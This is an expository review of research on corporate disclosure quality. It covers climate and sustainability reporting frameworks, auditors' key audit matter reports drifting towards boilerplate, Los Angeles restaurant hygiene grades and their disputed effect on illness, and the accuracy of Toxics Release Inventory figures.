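The TCFD result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues, who found less fluff after companies adopted the framework, but both findings can be right because the studies measured different things. Bingler and colleagues looked at companies that had declared support for the TCFD, which a company can do without following its recommendations, and scored only the climate commitments in annual reports. Kim and colleagues looked at whether American companies' sustainability documents followed the framework, and scored every kind of sentence.

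In an earlier study, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained ClimateBERT to sort climate sentences under the TCFD's four headings and applied it to six years of annual reports by more than 800 TCFD supporters. The amount of disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points from 2017, when the recommendations were launched, to 2020.

Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Disclosure on strategy and on metrics and targets, the sections investors need most, stayed low except in energy and utilities. British slavery statements also tended to describe procedures rather than give results.

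Because the study covered only supporters, it couldn't show how they differed from other companies. Later research that included non-supporters found that supporters disclosed significantly more than others after 2017 on governance, strategy and risk management, but not on metrics. The finding that figures are the hardest to obtain therefore holds up better than the claim that support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk.

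Bingler and colleagues also compared the index with companies' emissions. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more than others did, but there was no significant relationship over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. Total emissions also include those of suppliers and customers, which are often estimated. The index may have become a useful warning sign as climate promises became common, but three or four years of data are not enough to be confident of that.

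*Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found a similar gap within the text. Among 828 American companies, those that wrote more about risk often made explicit commitments too, but their tone had little to do with whether they set quantitative targets such as net zero. Larger companies and heavier emitters described more commitments and actions than their peers, but did not consistently back them with targets.

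### Industry-specific standards

SASB decided which topics matter in each industry, so that a bank would report on data security and a cruise line on fuel. It released its standards sector by sector, which let Rouen and colleagues compare companies that had a standard with companies that did not yet have one. They trained a program to recognise SASB's topics in the reports of S&P 500 companies and measured how much text covered each topic.

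Companies already wrote 48% more on the topics SASB considered financially material to their sector than on other topics. After a standard appeared, disclosure on material topics rose by 11% relative to immaterial ones. The timing also suggests that the standards had an effect. Companies that helped write them increased their material disclosure during the drafting, while other early reporters did not change theirs in those years but caught up after publication.

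This is some of the better evidence that a voluntary standard can change what companies discuss. It doesn't show that companies became more specific, because the program measured how much they wrote about a topic, and a company can write several generic paragraphs about fuel. The program also learned the topics from words in SASB's own standards, so companies that picked up SASB's vocabulary might have scored higher without adding much information.

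Rouen and colleagues also found that companies' language became more alike over time, both within and across sectors. *Discourse vs emissions* interprets similar wording as imitation that makes reports less useful for decisions. That is possible, although the topics of the European shareholder letters were not reliably similar within industries. Following the same standard also leads companies to use some of the same terms, as happened after they adopted international accounting rules. The cruise lines' reports would have been more useful if the companies had measured fuel and emissions in more similar ways.

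### What compulsion did to the text

A legal duty to report may not fix the problems of voluntary reporting if companies can still choose what to say. The EU's 2014 directive required companies to report but left them nearly all of their discretion over content. A study of STOXX Europe 600 companies compared those that had started reporting before the directive took effect with those that began only when they had to. The researchers expected more boilerplate from the second group, because companies that had stayed silent probably had more to lose from being specific.

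The main comparison covered 40 companies that began sustainability reporting voluntarily and 37 that waited for the mandate, with reports from 2012 to 2020. The researchers measured boilerplate by readability, using formulas such as the Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and more complex words. They compared each company's annual report before it began sustainability reporting with its combined reports afterwards. The volunteers' scores didn't change significantly, while the compelled companies' text became significantly harder to read by comparison.

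The result matches the prediction, but readability is a poor measure of boilerplate. A generic sentence like "We care about our planet" is very easy to read, while a precise account of how a factory calculates its methane emissions is harder. The finding suggests that reluctant companies wrote less clearly, but it is weaker evidence that they copied stock phrases.

The researchers also found that the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares narrowed for volunteers, a sign that investors felt better informed. They report that the gap widened for compelled companies, but their figures imply almost no change, because a fall of 0.135 shared by both groups was offset by a rise of 0.146 for compelled companies. The market value of compelled companies fell relative to their assets, while that of volunteers did not. So the volunteers' reports seem to have helped investors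 and the compelled companies' reports seem not to have, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The CSRD gave companies much less freedom, but the first evidence on its effects is not encouraging either. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, calculated the Cheap Talk Index for companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large euro-area companies. The median rose from 0.550 in the 2020–2023 reports to 0.592 in the reports for 2024, the first year under the new rules.

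The tone also became more cautious. Before the change, the typical report had about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks, but in 2024 it had about equal numbers of each. Bax and colleagues conclude that companies became more open about risk while making vaguer promises.

They are cautious about the cause because they had one year of data and no comparison group. Cheap talk had already been rising for a decade in the annual reports that Bingler and colleagues studied, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The index also excludes figures in tables, where a company following detailed standards would put many of them, so a fair test of the CSRD would have to include the tables.

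Other mandates have had better results. According to Bingler and colleagues, French companies disclosed much more on strategy and on metrics and targets after France began in 2016 to require detailed climate reports from large financial institutions. According to research cited by Bax and colleagues, New Zealand's compulsory climate reports improved disclosure quality and led investors to move money towards companies with lower emissions. Both countries required specific climate information, whereas the EU's 2014 directive let companies choose their own framework.

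### What compulsion did to emissions

The best evidence on company conduct comes from the UK, which in 2013 began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Companies had to report a quantity in a standard form, so they could not comply with a general statement about their values.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared British companies with similar European companies that Britain's disclosure mandate did not cover. The British companies reduced their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross margins didn't change significantly, so the reductions do not seem to have been prohibitively expensive.

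The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper by Downar and colleagues estimated it at 14% to 18%, depending on the method. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, studied the same law and estimated about 16%. They also describe the operational changes behind the cuts as costly. All the estimates found a reduction, but policymakers would be wise to plan around the lower figure.

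These results don't contradict the findings from the EU's 2014 directive. The British research measured emissions but not whether the surrounding prose improved, while the European research measured readability and investors' responses but not conduct. The rules also differed greatly. A company that has to publish its emissions every year knows that investors, campaigners and its own board can see whether they have risen. It faces much less of that pressure if it can choose its own framework and wording. The comparison suggests that what a mandate requires matters more than whether reporting is compulsory.

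### Limited and reasonable assurance

Brookings argues that a trusted reporting system needs outside assurance as well as standards. Sustainability reports can receive two main levels of assurance.

Under limited assurance, the outside firm mostly asks questions and looks for implausible results. For an emissions figure, it might ask how staff calculated the total and compare it with the previous year's total and the company's fuel use. It then states that nothing has come to its attention to suggest a material error. Under reasonable assurance, the level used in financial audits, the firm also tests the company's controls and checks samples of meter readings and fuel invoices. It then gives an opinion that the figure is fairly stated.

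The CSRD requires limited assurance, and the EU abandoned the stricter level, reasonable assurance. American companies generally choose which level to buy, if any. They can also choose which parts of a report the assurer checks, so a badge on the cover may apply to electricity use at head office but not to emissions from the factories. For this reason, *Is ESG Assurance a Genuine Signal of Sustainability?* (Wang, Bams and Jiao, 2025) sorts the items that assurers checked at European companies into material and immaterial ones.

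There is little evidence on whether assurance makes the text more informative. Enriques, Romano and Tuch (2025), in *Sustainability Assurance*, note that legal scholars have largely overlooked the subject. Altiorem reports that Kim and colleagues found assurance, like most of the frameworks, was associated with less fluff and more tables, but also with less specific and less quantitative prose. Across assurance and these frameworks, the declines ranged from 3% to 11% for specificity and from 4% to 14% for quantitative sentences. The result for assurance was not among the clearest in the study's main test, so this should count as a weak association.

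Assurance could plausibly remove exaggeration without adding detail. A company that expects its report to be checked has a reason to delete "we lead the industry in recycling", but also to delete a precise figure backed by poor records. The assurer then judges whether the remaining statements are accurate, and a vague one such as "we aim to reduce waste" is hard to fault.

The evidence from audited financial statements is more encouraging. A study of EU companies found that climate disclosures in these statements matched exposure to climate risk more closely than voluntary disclosures elsewhere did. The audited disclosures also seemed to displace statements that commit a company to little. But accounting rules determine much of what financial statements contain, such as an explanation of why a company has reduced the value of a coal plant. The audit and the accounting rules probably both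 contributed, and the study can't easily separate their effects.

### CDP's grades

CDP goes further than the other frameworks by grading the answers to its questionnaire. Grades run from A to D−, and a company that CDP asks to respond gets an F if it doesn't provide enough information. The lower grades mainly reflect how complete the answers are. A company must also show that it manages its environmental effects and follows good practice to get a higher grade.

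An F shows that a company didn't disclose, which should reduce the advantage of saying nothing. Letter grades are also easy to compare, even for people who would never read the questionnaire. But these benefits are inferred from the design of the grading system, and the research on frameworks doesn't test them. Kim and colleagues' results concern companies' use of frameworks, not the grades they received, and CDP was not among the three frameworks with the clearest associations.

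The answers behind the grades are also less uniform than one would expect from the grades. Hang and colleagues describe a mix of structured figures and free text that varies so much that companies are hard to compare. They developed a common scoring guide and used language models to apply it to the answers from 2010 to 2020. CDP similarly has to grade each company on its own account of itself, so at the lower levels a company can improve its grade by answering more fully, without reducing its emissions.

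## Auditors' reports on key audit matters

In the cases so far, companies wrote their own disclosures. An auditor's report comes from an outside accountancy firm that checks a company's annual accounts and tells shareholders whether they can rely on them. The auditor has less reason than the company to hide the company's problems. Since 2013, regulators have also required auditors to describe the hardest parts of each audit and have told them to avoid stock phrases. Specific wording should therefore have a good chance of lasting in these reports.

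### From a standard opinion to key audit matters

Auditors' reports used to give a pass or fail in fixed wording. ICAEW's *Extended audit report*, a guide from a British accountancy body, describes the old reports as virtually the same unless the auditor disagreed with the company's accounting or could not get enough evidence. Because of this uniformity, readers who knew the usual text could quickly spot a departure from it, but they learned nothing about which figures had worried the auditor. Tony Cates, KPMG's UK head of audit, calls the old text "boilerplate" in PoliticsHome's *KPMG announces radical new approach to its audit reports*.

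Dissatisfaction with auditors' reports grew after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator that later commissioned the study of slavery statements, told auditors of large listed companies to describe the risks of material misstatement (error or fraud in the accounts) that had most affected the audit. Auditors also had to explain how they had applied materiality and summarise the scope of their work.

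International standards introduced a similar duty for financial years ending on or after 15 December 2016. They call these subjects key audit matters, meaning the most significant matters in the audit. The US followed in 2019, starting with the largest companies. Its equivalent, called critical audit matters, must be material to the accounts and involve "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment".

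The auditor chooses key audit matters from the issues it has discussed with the company's board or audit committee. It narrows these to the ones that needed significant attention, and then to the most significant. For each, it must explain why the matter was so significant and how the audit dealt with it. The current British rules, in the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), call for language that "minimizes the use of standardized phrases and terminology". They also acknowledge that descriptions may become "overly standardized and less useful over time".

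### One matter described in two ways

European auditors often report on goodwill, the amount a company paid for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. The company must write goodwill down, or impair it, if the business no longer looks likely to earn enough to justify the figure, so the auditor has to judge management's forecasts. Here are two invented descriptions of the same matter.

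Generic: "Goodwill is significant and its valuation requires management judgement. We challenged the key assumptions in management's forecasts and found them to be reasonable."

In a specific report, the auditor might write, "Management expects Orvane, which accounts for £210 million of goodwill, to grow by 9% a year until 2030. Orvane has grown by 2% a year since 2021 and has missed four successive forecasts. At 4% growth, its estimated value would exceed its book value by £5 million instead of £60 million. We consider the forecast optimistic but the valuation acceptable."

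The names and figures are made up, but the FRC has described a real audit of a business with ambitious forecasts, slow recent growth and a history of optimism. Both versions give a reason for the auditor's concern and mention a response, but only the specific one shows that a moderate disappointment would use up most of the safety margin.

An auditor might hesitate to publish the specific version because, under the FRC's standard, auditors should try not to become the source of "original information", meaning facts the company has not made public. If the company had never disclosed Orvane's missed forecasts, the auditor could encourage management to disclose them, or publish them itself if it considered them necessary to explain the matter and no law prevented it. The auditor, though independent, therefore still depends partly on what the company has chosen to disclose.

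### Early improvement and later convergence

The British reform worked at first. Seebeck and Kaya (2023), in *The Power of Words*, found that auditors' reports became more readable and specific, and contained more evaluation and visual aids. Firms also had a commercial reason to make an effort. ICAEW notes that a good report could help them stand out when competing for audits, and there was an awards ceremony for the reports.

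In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), the FRC reviewed 278 reports from the second year, covering nearly 80% of the largest companies on the main British market. The FRC welcomed a trend towards more detailed descriptions of risk but found that innovation had slowed. Investors still wanted more precision. According to ACCA (2016), another accountancy body, the FRC reported that words like "significant" did not necessarily give them enough information.

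*Back to where it started?* (Seebeck, 2024) provides the main evidence on what happened next, following British reports over a longer period. Over time, companies' reports became more similar to their own from the previous year and to those of their peers, and they contained more boilerplate language. Seebeck concludes that audit firms gradually developed standard blocks of text for key audit matters. *Interpretations and Compliance of Key Audit Matter Disclosures in European Firms* (Yeap, Elms and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the same research and adds that the reports became less specific.

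The reports are still more informative than they were before 2013. The old opinion didn't cover individual risks, and even a formulaic paragraph on goodwill shows readers where the auditor spent its time. But the later decline is hard to dismiss as the view of someone who never thought the reform worked, because the researcher who reported it in 2024 had also helped document the early gains.

The FRC's *Snapshot 1* measured boilerplate in 396 reports issued in 2021 as the proportion of text made up of common four-word phrases. Banks averaged 0.45 and financial services companies, many of them investment funds, averaged 0.65. Longer reports generally scored lower, but no report scored below about 0.3. The FRC attributes this minimum to wording that auditing standards require.

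Required wording probably can't explain all of the boilerplate. If that wording took up 2,100 words, or 30% of a typical 7,000-word report on a FTSE 100 company, it would make up only about 11% of a report as long as Shell's, which ran to more than 19,000 words. Since even long reports stayed at about 0.3 or above, auditors seem to use more stock phrases as they write more. Some of these phrases may be ordinary grammar, which Lang and Stice-Lawrence tried to exclude from their boilerplate measure.

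Evidence from other countries is more mixed. Yeap and colleagues cite Küster's research on a broader European sample, which found that descriptions became slightly more specific to the client but also longer and more standardised. An auditor can produce this combination by inserting a few company facts into a standard paragraph. In Australia, a study of more than 3,000 audit reports found that 70% of companies disclosed the same key audit matters, according to *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (2022). The auditors could still have described those matters quite differently.

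Yeap and colleagues scored 13,797 yearly reports from 28 European countries between 2016 and 2022 from 0 to 7 on how closely they followed the international standard. Scores improved moderately. Auditors became more selective and referred more often to management's explanations, but their descriptions grew longer and more complex. Reports from the UK and the Netherlands, which adopted the reform early, scored consistently lower than the rest.

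Yeap and colleagues suggest that reporting had become routine in those two countries. This fits Seebeck's findings, but the index does not measure specificity and penalizes length, so a long description full of useful facts could lose marks.

The American evidence is less direct. Research that Yeap and colleagues cite, including work on critical audit matters, generally finds that auditors report more matters for larger and riskier companies. American auditors therefore seem to adjust the number of matters to the client, but this does not show whether their wording has converged. They have also had less time to develop habits, because the requirement did not apply to most smaller companies until December 2020.

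### Whether investors used the reports

Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) tested the reform while the expanded reports were still new. In *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, they used the four years around the change to compare companies that switched to the new report with companies that kept the old one. They found no significant change in investors' reactions to the reports, in audit fees or in audit quality.

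Later research on the same reform suggests this is because investors had already learned about most of the risks from earlier annual reports and earnings announcements. The tests could have detected an average price movement of about 0.14% for each additional risk, so any effect they missed would be small.

Seebeck and Kaya found that most of their measures had no connection with investors' reactions, but they report initial evidence that more specific descriptions were associated with positive reactions. Seebeck's later study found that the positive effect of precise reporting weakened as reports became more alike. This may be because investors stop reading closely when most of the text is familiar, and so miss the precise passages.

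Share prices are also a narrow test of usefulness. Maroun, Duboisée de Ricquebourg and Ecim (2025), in *'Standard KAMs', 'Canary KAMs', and 'Naughty KAMs'*, interviewed experienced investors, who did not price the number or type of key audit matters directly but could use them to supplement their own view of a company's risks. A report that confirms an investor's suspicions may be useful even if the share price doesn't move.

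### Stable risks or standard text

Repetition may be harmless, as it was for the factory on a flood plain. If Orvane's forecasts remain the main risk, an auditor who rewrote the paragraph for variety would not be informing anyone. Measures other than year-on-year similarity are better at separating a stable business from a drift towards standard text:

| What to measure | If the business is stable | If the text is drifting |
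|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the company's previous report | High | High |
| Similarity to other companies' reports | Steady | Rising |
| Text after the company's circumstances change | Changes with the facts | Stays much the same |

Seebeck's finding on peers is therefore more worrying than the finding on stickiness, because unchanging risks would not explain why a company's audit report grows more like its competitors' every year. But a drop in the number of key audit matters could also make reports more similar. The FRC found that the average number had fallen since the reform, and if auditors dropped the unusual ones first, the reports would look more alike even if the wording of the remaining matters stayed the same.

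The most convincing test is whether the text predicts later events. Küster, Steindl and Göttsche (2025), in *The informational content of key audit matters*, used a language model for financial text to analyse matters about goodwill, and found that these predicted companies' later impairments. This is good evidence that converged text can still be informative. Researchers could repeat the test for each year since the reform. A decline in predictive accuracy would be strong evidence of drift, while steady accuracy would support the harmless explanation.

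A change of auditor is another test, because a new firm is reporting on the same business. Several studies cited by Yeap and colleagues found that key audit matters changed after a rotation, though others did not. Even a clear change would be ambiguous, since the new firm might see the risks differently or just use its own template.

Audit partners influence the wording of the documents they check. Mauritz, Nienhaus and Oehler (2021), in *The role of individual audit partners for narrative disclosures*, compared about 3.3 million pairs of companies. When two companies shared an audit partner, the wording of their management reports was 30% more similar and that of the notes to their accounts 48% more similar. Companies write those documents themselves, so partners could well have more influence on the text that auditors write.

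### Why an independent author still converged

An auditor's independence weakens one motive for vague text, the wish to hide one's own bad news, but does little about the others. A precise criticism may upset a client or be cited in a lawsuit, and ACCA's article blames lawyers for some of the language in the early reports. Original text also takes senior staff time to write and review.

Concentration in the audit market makes convergence even easier. Four firms issued 82% of the 396 reports sampled in the FRC's *Auditor reporting*, and PwC alone issued 100. An audit firm can put the same paragraph into a hundred reports by changing its template, whereas a stock paragraph in disclosures that companies write themselves has to spread from one company to another.

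The rule against standardised language was also hard to enforce, because it concerns style and there is no obvious point at which an auditor has broken it. The international accounting standards that reduced boilerplate required particular facts. The FRC's standard does this for materiality by requiring auditors to state the threshold they used. Auditors may all calculate it in a similar way, but readers still get a figure for the company being audited. For a key audit matter, however, the auditor decides which facts to include.

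A related British duty shows that a broad question can work badly. Since 2016, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers have had to explain how far their audit could detect irregularities, including fraud. The FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026) acknowledges wide criticism that the duty produced boilerplate. Audits follow common methods, so the honest answer is probably similar for many companies. Auditors would have less room to give the same answer if they were asked which fraud risks they tested and what they found.

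### The 2026 revision

When the FRC (2026) announced changes to three auditing standards in June, it said auditors' reports are "often filled with boilerplate language". Some of the changes remove generic text. Auditors can refer readers to a description of their responsibilities on the FRC's website, and need to mention certain legal checks only when something is wrong. None of the 396 reports from 2021 disclosed anything substantive under those checks.

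Another change requires auditors to give a "key observation", such as a conclusion or the result of their tests, on each key audit matter where it is relevant to readers. In the Orvane example, the conclusion that the forecast was optimistic would qualify. The FRC had proposed requiring an observation on every matter, which 17 respondents supported and three opposed. Some respondents feared that this would create more boilerplate, so the FRC put more emphasis on relevance. That should prevent some empty observations, but it also lets an auditor avoid an awkward one by judging it irrelevant.

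Auditors of companies that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must also describe how internal controls affected the audit. Nine respondents opposed this duty, some because they expected more boilerplate. The FRC kept it but dropped guidance suggesting that auditors explain why they had not relied on a company's controls, partly because the explanations might have become generic. The revised standards apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so the first reports for most companies with calendar-year accounts will appear in early 2028.

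## Restaurant hygiene grades and toxic release figures

Even independent auditors drifted towards stock phrases when regulators let them choose the wording. Two older American disclosure programs allowed almost no such freedom. Restaurants in Los Angeles County display a letter grade from a government inspector, and factories that handle toxic chemicals report how many pounds of each they released.

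People did act on restaurant hygiene grades and toxic release figures, which supporters of disclosure often present as successes. But re-analysis failed to confirm the best-known evidence that hygiene grades prevented illness, and both systems have produced figures that are hard to trust.

### The card in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance on hygiene cards, which took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had for years checked each restaurant about twice a year, but restaurants did not have to show diners the results.

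An inspection starts from 100 points, and the inspector deducts a set number for each violation. In 1998 inspectors deducted 5 points for a food temperature violation, 3 for evidence of cockroaches, and 2 for a working but dirty toilet. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the card showed the numerical score instead of a letter. A restaurant with only those three violations would have scored 90 and displayed an A.

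Each city in the county decided whether to require restaurants to post their grade cards. In cities that had not required it, inspectors still issued a card, but the restaurant could choose not to display it.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores and quarterly revenue for 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998, along with hospital admissions across California. They estimated the following effects:

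| Outcome | Compulsory posting | Voluntary posting |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for food-borne illness | −20% | −13% |

Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Under compulsory posting, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to the average restaurant. Revenue rose by only 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell by 1% at C-grade ones.

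Scores rose almost as much where posting was voluntary as where it was compulsory, which might suggest that unravelling works once sellers have a standardised format. Jin and Leslie caution that restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected posting to become compulsory soon. The revenue figures also suggest that diners did not treat a missing card as bad news. Under voluntary posting, restaurants with a B or a C did not do reliably worse than those with an A. News coverage had stressed the compulsory rule, so diners may have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. Restaurants with poor grades could then hide among those that had no grade yet, as informed companies hide among uninformed ones in the economic models.

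Scores might have risen only because inspectors became more lenient once a low grade could drive customers away. Jin and Leslie therefore relied mainly on the hospital data to show that hygiene itself had improved.

### The salmonella outbreak

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the hospital data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, they had found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied too much for the trial to have a good chance of detecting even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they collected admissions from 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella illness going back to 1964.

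The longer records showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history. It struck the south of the state and peaked around 1994, and the main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they captured the decline but not the rise. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grade cards.

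Orange County, next to Los Angeles, did not grade its restaurants. Between 1997 and 1998 its rate of reported salmonella illness fell by 41%, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced the cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. The estimated effect there was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

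The model's second problem was its comparison with other digestive illnesses. It assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these followed the same trend as food-borne illnesses, but admissions for food-borne illness were falling while admissions for the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues allowed separate trends and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

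Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding in a published reply. They still found a decline relative to California as a whole, but agreed that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that this might be because the Los Angeles cards had also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

It seems unlikely that the grade cards caused the drop in illness across Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) point out in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that illness had been falling since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, yet the drop appeared across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak explains this timing much better than the cards do.

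Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so these still stand. It is less certain that kitchens became cleaner. The best remaining evidence is that deductions for faults in the building, such as poor ventilation or broken lavatories, fell by 19%. Inspectors can't easily overlook such faults, because a colleague may notice them on the next visit. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but there is no longer good evidence that the cards reduced hospital admissions.

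The original finding had already influenced policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after 2003, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the effect on illness in 61% of the adoption debates they identified.

### Scores that stop at 90

Inspection scores were spread smoothly before the grade cards were introduced. Jin and Leslie found that the scores afterwards had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. They think it more plausible that inspectors ignored a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short, though some restaurants may have cleaned just enough to reach 90.

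Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, tested this using Los Angeles inspections from 2014 to 2016. For eleven kinds of violation, inspectors could deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. If a restaurant has already lost 8 points when the inspector finds one of these violations, a 2-point deduction leaves it with 90 and an A, while a 4-point deduction leaves it with 88 and a B.

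Restaurants near the cutoff for a higher grade were 28% to 40% more likely to receive the smaller deduction, even compared with restaurants that had better hygiene. Makofske estimates that manipulation improved the grade in 27% of the inspections where the choice of deduction could affect it.

In 2017 the county tried to make an A harder to earn by deducting 3 extra points when a restaurant had more than one 4-point violation. But the new rule also gave inspectors new reasons to be lenient. If a restaurant had lost 4 points for one serious violation and an inspector could deduct 2 or 4 for another, the old rule gave it an A either way, with 94 or 92. Under the new rule, the larger deduction lowers its score to 89 and its grade to a B. Makofske (2025) estimates in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* that where the new rule made the letter grade depend on this choice, inspectors became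 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction.

The inspectors who responded most to letter grades appeared to be stricter than their colleagues when no grade was at stake, so replacing them might make the scores less accurate overall. Showing the score on the card could work better. An 89 and a 90 look almost the same to a diner, so a restaurant would gain much less from an extra point.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found other problems in a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A, so the grade, much like boilerplate, did little to distinguish one restaurant from another. Grades varied more in New York, but a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. The city also diverted inspectors from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades.

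### What a factory reports

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Manufacturers with at least ten employees must report on any listed chemical if they make or process more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Toxics Release Inventory*. They report how much of each chemical they released into air, water and land and how much they sent elsewhere as waste, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The 2010 data covered 650 chemicals and almost 21,000 facilities, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory Doesn't Offer Full Picture of Pollution*.

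An invented example shows what these figures let a reader do. Two factories in the same county make painted metal parts and report the following releases into the air:

| Pounds released in a year | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Toluene, a paint solvent | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Chromium compounds | 20 | 600 |
| Total | 48,020 | 12,600 |

The reader can see at once that A released four times as much toluene as B, and that B released 30 times as much chromium as A. Next year's report will show whether either has improved.

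Suppose the law had instead asked each factory to describe its approach to pollution. A writes, "We take our environmental responsibilities seriously and work continually to reduce our emissions." B writes, "Protecting our neighbours is central to how we operate." Both statements may be sincere, but readers can't use them to compare the factories, and either factory could have published the other's.

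Readers still can't tell from these figures which factory is more dangerous to live near. A releases more by total weight, but some chromium compounds cause cancer, and a pound of one of these is far more harmful than a pound of solvent. The inventory also combines all chromium compounds in one figure, so readers don't know how much of B's 600 pounds is the cancer-causing kind.

The EPA published the first toxic release figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day of publication, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value. Investors knew that factories polluted, but many had evidently underestimated how much. By contrast, the wording of the compulsory cybersecurity sections in American annual reports had no detectable effect on share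 prices. The comparison is a little unfair to the cybersecurity rule, because there was no public record of toxic releases before the inventory.

### Whether pollution fell as much as the reports did

Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999, and were 30% lower in 2010 than in 2001. It is hard to know how much of this was due to disclosure, because there are no earlier records to show whether releases were already falling before 1988, and because Congress tightened the limits on toxic air pollution in 1990. The evidence that Britain's carbon reporting rule reduced emissions is stronger, because that research had a comparison group.

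Some of the reported fall may also not have been real. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that factories reported with concentrations at EPA pollution monitors. Large reported drops did not always coincide with similar drops at the monitors. The monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that a particular factory misreported.

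De Marchi and Hamilton's second test used the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. Numbers that people make up often don't follow it. The figures reported for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the pattern, and de Marchi and Hamilton conclude that factories were not estimating these emissions accurately. The test can't distinguish deliberate false reporting from crude estimates or rounding.

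Crude estimates are common because the EPA doesn't require factories to measure what leaves their chimneys. Many multiply their production by a standard emissions rate, often decades old. The news organisation ProPublica found that a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, had made badly inaccurate estimates. The plant had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. These figures made the area look like one of the country's worst hot spots for cancer-causing air.

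The increase was an error. Boeing had started counting all the chromium-containing material it bought, without subtracting what ended up on aircraft or in its filters. The EPA had asked about the figures, but accepted the plant's assurance that they were correct. Oregon's regulator had much lower figures because it requires factories to submit their calculations and then checks them.

ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29% acknowledged errors. That rate probably doesn't apply to the whole inventory, because a facility that overstates its emissions is more likely to be among the 200. ProPublica also notes that companies correct overstatements more readily than understatements.

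The EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes some of the agency's checks. The agency looks for large changes in certain releases, figures that conflict with what a factory told other EPA programmes, and factories that report the same quantities for more than two years. The last check tests for stickiness, and it works better on emissions figures than on prose because a factory's emissions are unlikely to be identical three years running.

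The EPA has concentrated its enforcement on missing reports. In the programme's first five years it fined 683 facilities for failing to file, but according to ProPublica it almost never penalises a company for filing a wrong number. When most figures are estimates, the agency would struggle to prove that one is wrong. Officials enforcing the British and Australian slavery laws face a similar difficulty with inadequate statements.

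### When people act on a disclosure

In their influential 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that a disclosure rule works only if the information becomes part of the decisions of both its readers and the organisation that discloses it. Readers need the information when they are making a choice, in a form they can use, and their choices must matter enough to the discloser to change its behaviour.

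Hygiene cards fit this account well. A diner sees the card at the door and can still go somewhere else. The owner notices the lost customers and can work out why they left, and has a reason to clean the kitchen if cleaning costs less than losing them. By contrast, a shopper choosing a shirt is unlikely to have the retailer's modern slavery statement in front of them, and the retailer loses little if the statement is empty.

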